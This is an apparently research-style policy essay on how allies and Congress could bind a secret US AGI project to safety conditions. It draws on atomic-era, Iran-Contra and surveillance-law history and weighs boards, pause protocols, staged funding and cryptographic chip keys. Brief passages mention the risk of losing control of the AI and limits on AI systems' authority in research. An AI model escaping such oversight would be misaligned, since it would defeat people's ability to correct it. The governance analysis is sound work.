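| July 1941 | MAUD Committee reports that a bomb is feasible | – |
| October 1941 | Roosevelt suggests joint work | 3 |
| July 1942 | Anderson warns Churchill | 9 |
| December 1942 | Roosevelt restricts the exchange of information | 5 |
| August 1943 | Roosevelt and Churchill sign the Quebec Agreement | 8 |
| August 1946 | Truman signs the McMahon Act | 36 |
| January 1948 | Britain gives up its veto | 17 |

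Roosevelt decided to restrict the exchange only 14 months after making his offer. Anderson saw the problem nine months after the offer, but by then the Americans no longer wanted a merger.

### Why Britain won a veto after falling behind

The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Roosevelt and Churchill signed on 19 August, committed each country never to use the bomb against the other. Neither would use it against a third country, or share information about it with anyone else, without the other's consent. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work and allocate scarce materials. Scientists working on the same problem would exchange information fully, but the committee would have to approve any exchange about the design and operation of large plants.

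The consent clause is the closest atomic precedent for an allied safety condition, because the American government accepted a limit on its own conduct. Britain obtained it eight months after losing access to most American research. Britain still had a little scientific leverage. In March 1943 Bush and Conant had decided that help from the physicist James Chadwick and one or two others would be worth the risk of showing them weapon secrets. But that help alone would hardly have won Britain a veto over American strategy.

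Churchill's stronger position came from the wider war. The two governments were planning the invasion of France together, and he could raise the atomic quarrel with Roosevelt in person, as he did in Washington in May. In July he complained to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, who was visiting London. Stimson had just argued with the British about the invasion and did not want to oppose them on everything. Harry Hopkins, Roosevelt's adviser, told him that the president had made Churchill a firm promise and had to keep it. Nothing suggests that Churchill threatened to withhold military cooperation, so part of his success came from influence rather than leverage in the strict sense.

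The clause also seemed a small concession in 1943, because Britain and the United States were fighting the same enemies and were unlikely to disagree about a target. In return, Churchill gave up any claim to the industrial and commercial benefits of atomic energy beyond what the president considered fair. American officials valued this because they had suspected that Britain wanted to use American research to build a profitable industry after the war.

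On 4 July 1945 the British representative on the committee formally agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan. The veto never delayed or changed an American decision. The clause about sharing information had more effect, but it constrained Britain. In 1944 the Americans discovered that Britain had promised France nuclear information in exchange for the use of French patents. They objected that this broke the agreement, and Britain broke its promise to France. A mutual right can therefore bind mainly the weaker partner.

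### How secrecy weakened the veto

Roosevelt never told Congress about the agreement, and it did not find out until 1947 (International Churchill Society, 2013). Secrecy probably made the veto possible, since legislators were unlikely to approve a foreign government's control over an American weapon. But it also meant that only the few people who knew of the promise could defend it or take it into account.

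Congress passed the McMahon Act without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. Its limits on sharing atomic information were so strict that British scientists lost access to papers they had written days earlier. *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944) had also promised Britain that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both governments agreed to end it. But the Americans couldn't find their copy in 1945. Somebody had filed it among a naval aide's papers, apparently thinking that "tube alloys", the British code name for the atomic project, related to naval guns or boilers. Groves doubted that the photocopy Britain supplied was genuine.

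Secrecy also made the agreement hard to replace. In November 1945 Truman signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* reports that American negotiators then pointed out that they might have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which would make it public and could upset talks on international control of the atom. It also reports that in spring 1946 Truman told Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, that the promised cooperation covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him it included help with building plants, as the British understood it to.

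An allied government would have the same difficulty with a private understanding that, for example, the project would consult it before deploying a new model. A later president or Congress might not know about the understanding, and the ally could not complain publicly without admitting that it had made a secret deal.

### The surrender of January 1948

By 1947 Britain had a different kind of leverage, a stockpile of uranium ore. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, Britain and the United States divided newly available ore equally. Britain's programme was still small, so it accumulated about 3,200 tons while the American programme ran short. When talks opened in December 1947, Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told the British and Canadians that raw materials were of urgent importance to the United States, according to the State Department's record, an admission that would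 normally weaken a negotiator.

But the British economy depended on American aid. On 16 November, Lovett had met two senators, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, to discuss atomic agreements and the Marshall Plan, the proposed programme of aid for European recovery. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Lovett wanted to end the British veto and move most of Britain's uranium to Canada, for storage or American use. Vandenberg, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, approved and said he would have to propose conditions on aid to Britain if Lovett did not succeed.

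In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador reported that he had stressed to a British negotiator the importance of keeping the matter out of congressional debate. The British would have understood that such a debate could threaten their aid. Their negotiators arrived with instructions not to give up any uranium, went home for advice halfway through the talks, and came back ready to agree.

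On 7 January 1948, a modus vivendi replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended the veto. The United States got all the output of the Belgian Congo's mines for two years, and Britain agreed to reduce its stockpile to what it needed for current operations. Britain received a limited exchange of information in nine areas. Lovett (1948) told Congress in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)* that this exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor".

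Lovett said that the British had changed their minds when he explained the American shortage and its consequences for Western security. His account is not neutral, because he was speaking to legislators who had demanded results, and his testimony survives only as a draft. British officials may well have accepted the security argument, but Vandenberg's warning also gave them a strong financial reason to agree. In terms of Nash's rule, the penalty for refusing outweighed the gain from Britain's ore. The episode also shows that a pivotal legislator can use a vote to remove a limit on the government.

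Britain had already decided, in January 1947, to make its own bomb. It tested one in October 1952, and in 1958 Congress amended the McMahon Act to allow close cooperation again. The Americans had more to gain from cooperating with a country that could build weapons without them. Britain also regained a say over nuclear use, though a narrower one. In January 1952 the two governments announced that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a matter for joint decision. Britain could demand this because the bombers depended on British airfields, whereas it could not take back the wartime research it had already shared.

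### Belgium and its uranium

Belgium's contribution was also hard to copy. The Shinkolobwe mine in the Belgian Congo had the richest uranium ore then known, and the United States had no comparable deposit. On 26 September 1944 the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, exchanged letters with the American ambassador and Anderson that gave the United States and Britain first claim on the ore. Spaak enclosed the terms with his letter, *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador* (1944).

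Besides payment, Belgium received a promise in Section 9a of the agreement, which the State Department later published. If Britain and the United States decided to use the ore as a source of energy for commercial purposes, they would let Belgium take part "on equitable terms". But they used the ore for bombs first, so for years they could take Belgium's uranium without owing it any atomic technology.

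Spaak had little to show his parliament. In August 1947, according to Time's *atomic age pure science*, a Communist senator asked what was happening to the Congo's uranium. Spaak, by then prime minister, could say only that the wartime agreement was still operating. In 1948 American officials planned talks with Belgium to "strengthen the hand of Mr. Spaak", in the words of the State Department's minutes, by expanding Belgium's supply of radioactive isotopes for research. By 1951 Belgium had drawn up a four-year atomic programme and wanted to discuss financing, according to the State Department's *Statement of the Position of the United States and the United Kingdom*.

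Belgium signed a wide-ranging agreement on civil atomic energy with the United States in June 1955, nearly 11 years after the original promise. Britain published a similar agreement that November, and a minister referred to it when a member asked on what conditions Belgium would supply uranium (Hansard, 1955). The American agreement was of real value to Belgium, which went on to build one of Europe's first power reactors of American design.

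Belgium's experience differed from Britain's partly because the two countries supplied different things. Belgium shipped ore every year and could keep raising its requests, whereas Britain provided most of its useful knowledge once. American officials wanted Spaak to remain politically secure because they would need the next shipment. Belgium's leverage weakened as new mines opened elsewhere in the 1950s. It never produced a limit on American weapons, because Belgium asked for money and technology instead.

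An ally bargaining over AI could avoid the fault in section 9a by fixing a date. For example, it could seek a promise that allied inspectors will be admitted before the first delivery of chips. If the promise instead took effect when the project reached "dangerous capabilities", American officials could decide when that had happened.

### What AI developers need from allies

Some AI inputs are even scarcer than uranium was. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares AI hardware with the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of states that restricts nuclear exports. Each of those goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

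| Input | Current supplier | Rough time to replace it | American counter-pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most advanced chip-making machines | ASML, in the Netherlands | Ten years or more | Export controls on American parts, tariffs, NATO's protection |
| Fabrication of leading AI chips | TSMC, mainly in Taiwan | Four to six years | Arms sales and protection against China, tariffs |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States | Three to five years for the Korean share | Military protection, tariffs, licences for Korean factories in China |
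| Data-centre sites | Many countries, but mostly the United States | Several months to three years | Refusal to license chip exports |
| Testing institutes | Britain's AI Security Institute and smaller bodies elsewhere | One to two years | Loss of access to American models |
| Diplomatic support | Each allied government | No close substitute for a particular ally | Trade, intelligence sharing, military protection |

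The times are estimates based on earlier projects. ASML delivered its first experimental extreme ultraviolet light machines in 2006, but chipmakers did not use the technology in mass production until about 2019. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Micron began building a large memory factory in Idaho in 2023 and expected its first output in 2027. By contrast, xAI said it built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days. Britain set up its institute in November 2023 and was testing leading models before release by late 2024.

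A supplier may have little leverage today even if its product would take ten years to replace. If the Netherlands blocked exports of new ASML machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the machines it already had, though it would run into trouble sooner if ASML also withdrew its engineers and spare parts. The ban would hurt Taiwan before it hurt the US government. If Taiwan stopped chip exports, the project would immediately lose its supply of new chips, but the ones already in its data centres would keep working for years.

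Suppose losing new chips would lower the project's value from 100 to 90 over its first year, but to 50 over three years. Under the earlier rule, the supplier could obtain a concession worth 5 from a government that cared only about the first year, and 25 from one that looked three years ahead. If the government could impose a penalty of 20, these figures would fall to 0 and 15. Officials who expected to build superintelligence within a year would have little reason to worry about an embargo that took three years to do serious damage. Allies should therefore bargain before the project buys its chips, especially if it plans to buy most of them in one large order.

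Testing institutes are easier to replace, but the Americans might accept help from Britain's institute simply because its staff know how to look for dangerous behaviour. Without that help, the project would be less well tested but would still continue, so the institute has little power to insist on a condition that American officials dislike.

An ally's diplomatic support is most valuable to Washington when many countries need to act together, for instance to keep advanced chips from a rival. The ally can withhold its vote or refuse to apply export controls with little immediate harm to itself. But the project can usually continue without that support, and an ally that drops export controls to punish Washington may also help the rival get ahead.

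### What Washington can threaten in return

American export-control rules can cover foreign products made with American technology, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in San Diego. Washington could use this to damage ASML's business, which would make it expensive for the Netherlands to refuse to export a machine. But Washington could not obtain the machine this way if the Dutch government still refused.

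Taiwan is more vulnerable, because it relies on the United States for weapons and possibly for direct help against a Chinese attack. Belfield makes the same point about East Asian allies generally, and doubts that Britain or France would protect those allies with their own nuclear weapons if the United States stopped doing so. A US threat to abandon Taiwan isn't fully believable while Taiwanese factories supply most advanced AI chips, since the United States could lose those factories to a blockade or a war. The threat becomes more believable as production moves to Arizona, because each new American factory gives the project another source of chips and reduces the harm the United States would suffer by abandoning Taiwan. Tariffs are a smaller threat, but US officials can impose them immediately.

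South Korea relies on American troops for protection against North Korea. Samsung and SK Hynix also run large factories in China and need American permission to send them advanced equipment. But Micron can't quickly replace the supply from both companies, so American officials would have to weigh any penalty against a serious shortage of memory chips.

In theory, allies with complementary inputs could do better by bargaining separately, like the two holders in the earlier example. If the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could each block the same gain of 40, each would get 10, and the American government would get the remaining 10. But this calculation ignores penalties. Washington can offer one ally lower tariffs and threaten another with higher ones, and an ally that holds out alone could suffer before the others come to its aid.

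So far, most of the pressure has come from Washington. From 2018, American officials urged the Dutch government not to let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and the Dutch withheld the export licence. In early 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict further chip-making equipment. These cases show that allied governments can legally stop exports by their own companies, and that they are accustomed to doing so at American request.

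### Have allies asked for safety conditions?

Allied governments have given little public sign of wanting to use their supply of chip-making machines, chips or memory to bargain for safety. None appears to have made that supply conditional on limits on American AI development or a right to inspect it. Such demands could be private. The British public did not learn of the Quebec veto until Churchill read the agreement to Parliament in 1954, almost 11 years after he signed it.

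Allied governments have reasons for restraint. Their companies earn large sums from American orders, and the governments themselves compete for AI investment. The United States also has no single project yet, so there is no obvious time to set conditions. Britain's institute tests American models under arrangements with the companies that develop them. Its staff may find problems, but these arrangements do not oblige the American government to act on them.

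Allied governments could start with a demand much smaller than an embargo. The Netherlands and Taiwan could announce that state AI projects, including their own, must admit outside safety inspectors to receive large exports in the future. If the rule applied to every buyer, officials in Washington would find it harder to describe it as an attack on the United States. It would still be risky, particularly for Taiwan.

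### What a joint project would give its partners

Belfield proposes that the United States and its allies avoid much of this conflict by building frontier AI together. The American government would lead a partnership with companies and with allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Members would share the expense of very large data centres, and allies would bring chips, researchers or electricity. Belfield compares the partnership with the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's contribution affects how much technology it receives and when.

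Allies' leverage in these negotiations would depend partly on what they could build without the Americans. Belfield imagines a rival project that would combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap electricity from Canada, France and Scandinavia. It might also slow an American project by keeping those resources from it. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which could have provided initial funding. But Belfield calls a rival project a second-best choice, mainly because East Asian countries could hardly risk losing American protection.

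Belfield considers three ways for members to make decisions:

- All of them could have to agree.
- They could vote by simple majority.
- They could have votes that partly reflected their contributions, as in the International Monetary Fund.

Belfield expects the United States to reject all three, since each could produce deadlock or let the others outvote it. More likely, American officials would decide after notifying or consulting the others. Allies would negotiate terms before joining, raise concerns afterwards, and withdraw if they were unhappy enough.

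The right to withdraw looks weak in this design, because the data centres would be in the United States under American security. An ally that left would leave behind the chips it had paid for and, as Britain did, the knowledge its researchers had shared. Belfield's plan to expand in stages partly corrects this, because members would decide every year or two whether to fund a new cluster. An ally could then hold back its next payment or shipment of chips, which would put it in a position more like Belgium's.

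Membership could also improve safety even if allies had no veto. A joint project would have to tell its members when a training run was due, how long it would take, and how much computing power and what data it would use. Belfield argues that people who have to explain a decision to several governments are less likely to take a reckless one. Belfield cites the Manhattan Project as a warning, but slightly overstates the case in saying that it gave allies no part in decisions, since Britain had its veto and two seats on the Combined Policy Committee. The committee met only eight times in its first two years, however, and a seat on an AI committee would be worth as little if the members had no staff inside the project.

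Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are much less hopeful about any American national project. They think it would carry a high risk of war and of losing control of the AI, and they want governments to build the means to halt dangerous development. Belfield answers part of this concern by arguing that the allies' combined lead would leave time for careful testing. This depends on members using the lead for testing, and members who all feared China could agree to hurry instead.

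The strongest control right in Belfield's paper comes from a separate proposal on chip exports. Designers could build chips that start a large training run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic keys. An ally with one of the keys could veto any such run without threatening to leave. The technology still needs development, and a government with physical possession of the chips might be able to bypass it. American officials would also resist giving a foreign government the power to stop their project. They might accept a narrower rule requiring the ally to approve any run that had passed agreed safety tests. Taiwan would need to have the feature built into the chips before shipping them.

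## Which conditions last after the leverage has gone

Britain's veto over the atomic bomb lasted less than five years, while the inspector general that Congress created in 2008 went on investigating fraud for more than a decade. The British depended on American officials to honour a secret promise, but the inspector general had his own staff, budget and legal powers. Four questions help to predict whether a condition will last:

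- Can an outsider see a breach? An outsider here is someone whose career and budget the project's managers don't control.
- Can someone punish a breach, for instance by withholding money or going to court?
- Does that power survive once the project no longer needs whoever won the condition?
- What would it cost officials to repeal the condition, or to get rid of the people who enforce it?

Suppose officials gain b by breaking a condition. Let q be the chance that an outsider notices in time to act, s the loss that outsiders can then impose, and r the cost of repeal. Officials who care only about these costs will keep the condition if

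b < q × s and b < r.

Suppose officials gain 10 by skipping a round of tests. If outsiders have an even chance of noticing and can impose a loss of 30, the expected loss is 15, so the officials run the tests. If secrecy cuts the chance of discovery to one in ten, the expected loss falls to 3, and the punishment would have to exceed 100 to deter them. Even a severe punishment fails if officials can dismiss the inspectors and lose only 2 by doing so.

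### Seven features for a state project

The most detailed list of conditions to test comes from Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. She imagines that the US government has put its development under direct control, takes no position on whether it should, and asks how to make the project less dangerous. She based her recommendations on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, and took many details from nuclear regulation, aviation and manufacturing. She recommends seven features:

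- Technical staff report to the project's leaders at fixed intervals, whenever computing power passes a set threshold, and whenever a model shows a capability on a danger list. They also get a channel for dissent and protection as whistleblowers.
- Staff and leaders can both pause training, and the project passes certain checkpoints only after showing that it is safe to continue.
- A civilian board of technical experts has binding authority over the most dangerous decisions.
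- An internal audit team checks safety practices, and a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
- A geopolitics division tracks rival countries' progress and plans for crises such as the theft of model weights.
- A verification project develops ways to check compliance with a future treaty limiting AI.
- A research plan limits how much authority AI systems have when they do the project's own research.

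She explains what to ask for but not how to get it. Her board needs an act of Congress, for example, but she does not discuss why Congress would pass one or what anyone could offer the president in return. She also accepts that her rules would slow the project, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a much more capable model is safe. Officials would therefore gain a lot by breaking the rules, so enforcement matters more.

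### Testing the board, the pause and the reports

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would approve or reject each training run at a new level of computing power, and each new use of a model in the project's research. The most important decisions would need a supermajority. Members would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as contractors who work there, so they could probably notice a breach. Her closest model for the board's binding powers is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five members set policy for nuclear reactors.

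But the president could probably dismiss the board. In March 2025 Trump fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Members of at least eight independent agencies sued over their removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*.

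On 29 June 2026, nine months after Hastings-Woodhouse's report, the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may remove at will anyone who exercises executive power on his behalf. The decision overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected independent commissions. A board that can stop a government training run almost certainly exercises executive power.

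The ruling left a possible exception for the Federal Reserve because the Fed follows a tradition that goes back to the country's first national banks, a history that an AI board would not have. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to let Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, stay in office while her case continued, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

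The pause protocol is much faster than any outside check. Any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted through a designated colleague. Whoever asked for the halt might have to justify it within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. The board would decide whether to restart. But outsiders would learn that a manager had ignored a request to stop only if someone inside told them. The protocol also depends on staff who are willing to use it, and automation may leave the project with fewer of them. If it is only an internal rule, the project's director can change it with a memo.

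A reporting duty would be easier to check, at least in part. Someone expecting a report every quarter will notice when none arrives. If reports are tied to computing power, the number due depends on the threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective computing power, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If reports followed the same thresholds, a project that increased its effective computing power sixteenfold would owe four, two or one, respectively. Outsiders would not notice a missing report about a dangerous new capability, though, because they would not know the capability existed.

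In her design, the reports go to the board, officials chosen by the executive branch, and the project's own audit and risk teams. None of these is clearly an outsider once the president can dismiss the board. The reporting duty would be much stronger if a congressional committee also received the reports.

| | Can an outsider see a breach? | Can someone punish it? | Does that power survive? | What does repeal cost? |
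|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Yes, while its members are independent | Yes, if officials or courts enforce its decisions | Doubtful, since the president can dismiss members | Little, because a dismissal needs no new law |
| Pause protocol | Only if staff speak out | The board can refuse to restart training | Only as long as the board's independence | Little, if it is an internal rule |
| Reporting duty | They can notice a missing scheduled report | Only if Congress receives the reports and acts | Yes, while the project needs Congress | A new law, if the duty is in a statute |

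### A statute with its own enforcer

Legislators could still discourage a president from dismissing the board by barring officials from spending money on large training runs while it lacks a quorum of Senate-confirmed members. A president who fired the board would then halt his own project until the Senate approved replacements. Without such a clause, the dismissals would stop the board's work but not the training. The National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump had dismissed a member and left it without a quorum. However, a Senate friendly to the president might quickly confirm replacements who approve everything.

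Moving the enforcer into the legislative branch would avoid the president's removal power. The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished executive power from powers "of an investigative and informative nature" that help Congress to legislate, and said Congress may create independent bodies to assist with its own functions. The Government Accountability Office already works this way, auditing federal programmes for Congress. Its head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. Inspectors in such an office could examine the project and report on it, but they could not order it to stop, so Congress would have to act on their findings itself.

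The law would also have to explicitly give them access. Under existing law, the president can stop the Government Accountability Office from suing for certain intelligence records, and officials could try to put many of an AI project's records in that category.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general for the project's internal audit, but the president could still dismiss that auditor. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. Ordinary civil servants may not be much safer from dismissal. After the June ruling, the ABA Journal quoted the law professor Gillian Metzger, who called the ruling's language exceptionally broad and thought it might apply to officials with civil-service protection.

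### Procedures as a way to bind an agency

Congress can also try to control an agency by prescribing how it makes decisions. Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast developed this idea in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987) and a second article two years later. They were concerned that a coalition in Congress may hold together only long enough to pass a law. Afterwards the agency may pursue its own aims, or a new majority may want something else. The coalition can't foresee every decision the agency will make, and it may be unable to pass a corrective law later.

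The coalition can, however, require the agency to announce its plans, consider evidence from certain groups, and defend its reasons in court. These steps take time and warn the coalition's supporters, who can object before the agency has committed itself. The coalition can also decide who carries the burden of proof. A company must prove that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 the government had to show that a chemical posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. Whoever carries the burden loses when the evidence is unclear. McCubbins and his colleagues called setting procedures to favour one side "stacking the deck". If it works, the agency keeps favouring the groups the coalition wanted to help, even after the coalition has broken up.

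In an AI project, the theory supports requiring a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Hastings-Woodhouse would make technical teams present one at each checkpoint. Training would stop if the teams couldn't prove the system was safe, even if nobody had proved it was dangerous.

The evidence that procedures bind agencies is mixed. In 1998, Steven Balla tested the theory on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older Americans, pays to doctors. He found that the comment procedure did not give an advantage to the doctors the reform was meant to help. A study of one rule at one agency can't refute the theory, but it shows that a right to comment doesn't always shift the result towards the intended beneficiaries.

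Some of Weingast's earlier work points to a different problem. In 1983 he and Mark Moran found that the Federal Trade Commission's choice of cases followed the preferences of the members of Congress who supervised it at the time. The commission became less aggressive after more conservative senators took over its oversight subcommittee. This is good evidence for congressional control, but it suggests that an agency may follow the current majority rather than the one that wrote its statute. A coalition worried about losing power needs protection against that shift.

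Procedures also need someone who can notice a breach and challenge it. An electricity company can read a proposed rule and sue over it, but almost nobody outside a classified AI project would know that it was about to train a model. Even people who suspected a breach might be unable to sue. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and campaigners who feared secret surveillance had no standing to sue, because they could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications. A burden of proof could still influence decisions inside the project, but only if someone independent judged the evidence.

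### Staged funding and the Boland Amendments

Staged funding, which Congress used in the 2008 financial rescue, renews Congress's leverage because the project must return for more money at every stage. Congress then doesn't have to rely on an old promise. Staged funding fails if officials can find money elsewhere.

In the 1980s Congress used its control of spending to limit the Reagan administration's support for the contras, rebels who were trying to overthrow the government of Nicaragua. The limits were called the Boland amendments, after Edward Boland, the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. *Iran-Contra Affair* (1987), the report of two congressional committees that investigated the affair, has a chapter on the history of the amendments.

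In December 1982 the House voted 411 to 0 to bar the CIA and the Defense Department from spending money "for the purpose of overthrowing the government of Nicaragua". Officials argued that only the American government's purpose counted, so they could still pay rebels who wanted an overthrow. A year later Congress capped support for the rebels at $24 million, which would last until June 1984 at the rate of spending at the time. The CIA reportedly tried to hide an overrun by charging a $1.2 million ship to its general budget.

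The strictest version took effect in October 1984. It prohibited the CIA, the Defense Department and any other agency "involved in intelligence activities" from directly or indirectly supporting the contras' war. Congress could release up to $14 million after 28 February 1985, but only if both houses approved. The Senate approved the release by 53 votes to 46, but the House rejected it by 248 to 180. Congress therefore withheld the money, as an approval rule for AI funding would be meant to let it do.

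Staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy advisers, took over support for the contras from the CIA, and the war went on. Saudi Arabia secretly gave the contras $32 million, more than Congress had allowed for the whole of 1984, and they also received some of the profits from secret arms sales to Iran. The officials involved later claimed that the council was not an intelligence agency. The only written legal opinion from the time that supported this claim came from a lawyer who had never practised before taking his government post, and nobody had told him what the staff were doing. John Poindexter, the national security adviser, kept the opinion secret because he feared that Congress would close the loophole.

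In August 1985 three congressional committees asked about the council's activities, and Poindexter's predecessor, Robert McFarlane, assured them that the staff were obeying the law. The operation became public only in October and November 1986, after Nicaraguan soldiers shot down a supply plane and a Lebanese magazine reported the arms sales. By then Congress had voted to resume military aid, and the ban had ended.

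Punishment was slow and incomplete. The Independent Counsel's *Summary of Prosecutions* records that 14 people faced criminal charges and 11 were convicted. President George H. W. Bush pardoned six people, and one case was dismissed because the administration would not declassify information needed for the trial. Courts overturned the convictions of Poindexter and Oliver North, who had run the operation. Congress had given both men immunity in return for testimony, and the appeals court feared that this testimony had affected witnesses at their trials, according to Brown University. The investigation took seven years and cost $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times (1994).

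People still disagreed about what had happened. Bush called it "a political dispute between the executive and legislative branches" (Los Angeles Times, 1994). The congressional majority had blamed a small group of zealots on the council's staff, in which case stricter supervision inside the executive branch might have prevented the evasion. The Independent Counsel, Lawrence Walsh, concluded instead that the staff were carrying out President Reagan's policy with the knowledge of senior officials in several departments. If so, an enforcer who answered to the president would have been of little use.

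A clause that bars officials from an uninspected AI project should therefore cover every federal agency and money from both foreign governments and companies. Legislators would also need their own inspectors, because asking officials whether they were obeying the law was not enough in 1985.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date, like the one on the Defense Production Act, helps those who want safety conditions only if it ends the project's powers and leaves the limits on them in place. Each Boland restriction on aid to the Contras lasted one fiscal year, so its supporters had to win a new vote every autumn, and in 1986 they lost.

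An expiry date gave Congress leverage over Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a surveillance law passed after the attacks of September 2001, but Congress did not use that leverage until a secret programme run under the section became public. The government was using the section to collect records of most Americans' telephone calls. Congress renewed it in 2010 and 2011, when many members did not know about this use. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed the programme in June 2013. When the section next expired, on 1 June 2015, its supporters could not pass a simple renewal, and a law signed the next day ended the bulk collection.

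An expiry date can also arrive too late. Four years passed between the last routine renewal and the reform, and an AI project could train several generations of models in that time. Expiry every six months would suit such a project better, though legislators might then renew the power automatically in must-pass bills. Requiring the inspectors' report before each renewal vote would help.

### Inputs kept in outside hands

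A holder that continuously supplies the project with an input can stop supplying it after a breach. It doesn't need a court to do this, and officials can't remove this power by changing a rule. But they can stockpile the input, find another supplier or take control of the source. The holder may also be unwilling to stop the supply if doing so would hurt its own business.

The fuel supply for India's Tarapur nuclear plant had several of these weaknesses. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to provide enriched uranium, and India accepted inspections at the plant. In 1978 Congress passed a law that made further exports depend on inspections at all of a buyer's nuclear sites. India refused, and in 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel instead. Outside supply kept the inspections at Tarapur in place, but it could not force India to accept inspections at all its nuclear sites once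 another seller was available.

The ideal input would be outside approval for each large training run, which Belfield's chips with cryptographic keys would require. An AI project could stockpile chips and spare parts, but it could not stockpile approvals before they were issued. This would work only if a government with physical control of the chips could not bypass the keys.

### Contract terms

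A contract gives a developer a legal claim if the government breaks a promise, but courts will usually award money rather than order the government to keep the promise. The leading example is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), which arose from the savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s. Many savings banks, known as thrifts, had failed, and the federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to pay everyone. Regulators persuaded healthier institutions to take over failing thrifts by letting them count an accounting asset called supervisory goodwill towards the capital they were legally required to hold. This was the amount by which the purchase price exceeded the value of the failing thrift's identifiable assets.

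The buyers took on the bad debts, and in 1989 Congress changed the rules so that the goodwill no longer counted. Three thrifts sued. Regulators had already seized two of them for holding too little capital, and the third survived by raising private money. The government argued that its regulators could not have promised away Congress's freedom to change the law.

Seven justices ruled for the thrifts, though not all for the same reasons. Four of them explained that the contracts left Congress free to change the law but made the government bear the financial risk of a change. The government therefore had to pay for the losses, but the thrifts did not get the goodwill rule back.

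Damages would be a poor remedy for a broken safety condition. If officials stopped inspections, most of the people put in greater danger would not be parties to the contract, and the developer might have lost no money. The contract could name a sum in advance, but courts generally refuse to enforce a sum that looks like a penalty rather than a reasonable estimate of loss. The contract also has to put the risk of new laws on the government. In its brief in a later case, *Hughes v. United States*, the Justice Department defended a ruling that the private investors had accepted that risk themselves. A developer should also put everything in the original contract. In another savings-and-loan case, the Federal Circuit upheld an award based on the first agreement and refused more under a later one.

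The courts were also slow. According to the encyclopaedia entry *United States v. Winstar Corp*, Congress's change to the law led to 122 cases with claims of about $30 billion, and the last case ended in December 2015, 26 years after the change.

Secrecy can prevent a court from deciding a dispute. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), contractors said the navy had caused delays to a stealth aircraft by withholding technical knowledge. The Supreme Court found that judges could not examine this defence without exposing military secrets, and left each side with whatever money it already had. A government that already had a developer's weights would probably be content with that outcome.

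### Ranking the devices for a secret, fast project

Secrecy makes breaches hard to see, and speed makes late punishment useless. The best devices therefore stop the project automatically unless someone outside agrees to let it continue. On that basis, they rank as follows:

| Rank | Device | Effect of secrecy | Effect of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A needed input in outside hands | Small, if the project must ask for each delivery | Small, if officials can't stockpile the input |
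| 2 | Staged funding with an approval vote | Serious, unless inspectors report to Congress | Moderate, if each stage covers one large training run |
| 3 | Expiry dates on the project's powers | Serious, for the same reason | Serious, unless the dates are close together |
| 4 | A statute with its own enforcer | Moderate, if the enforcer has access | Serious, if the president can dismiss the enforcer or a court must act |
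| 5 | Contract terms | Severe, since a court may be unable to hear the case | Severe, since damages may take years |

The device ranked first is partly theoretical. If nobody develops reliable chip keys, and the project fills its data centres before allies or developers set any conditions, outsiders may have no input they can withhold quickly. Staged funding would then be the strongest device, provided the project depends on public money. Expiry dates are nearly as strong, but they usually offer one decision about the whole project, while funding can be tied to a particular training run.

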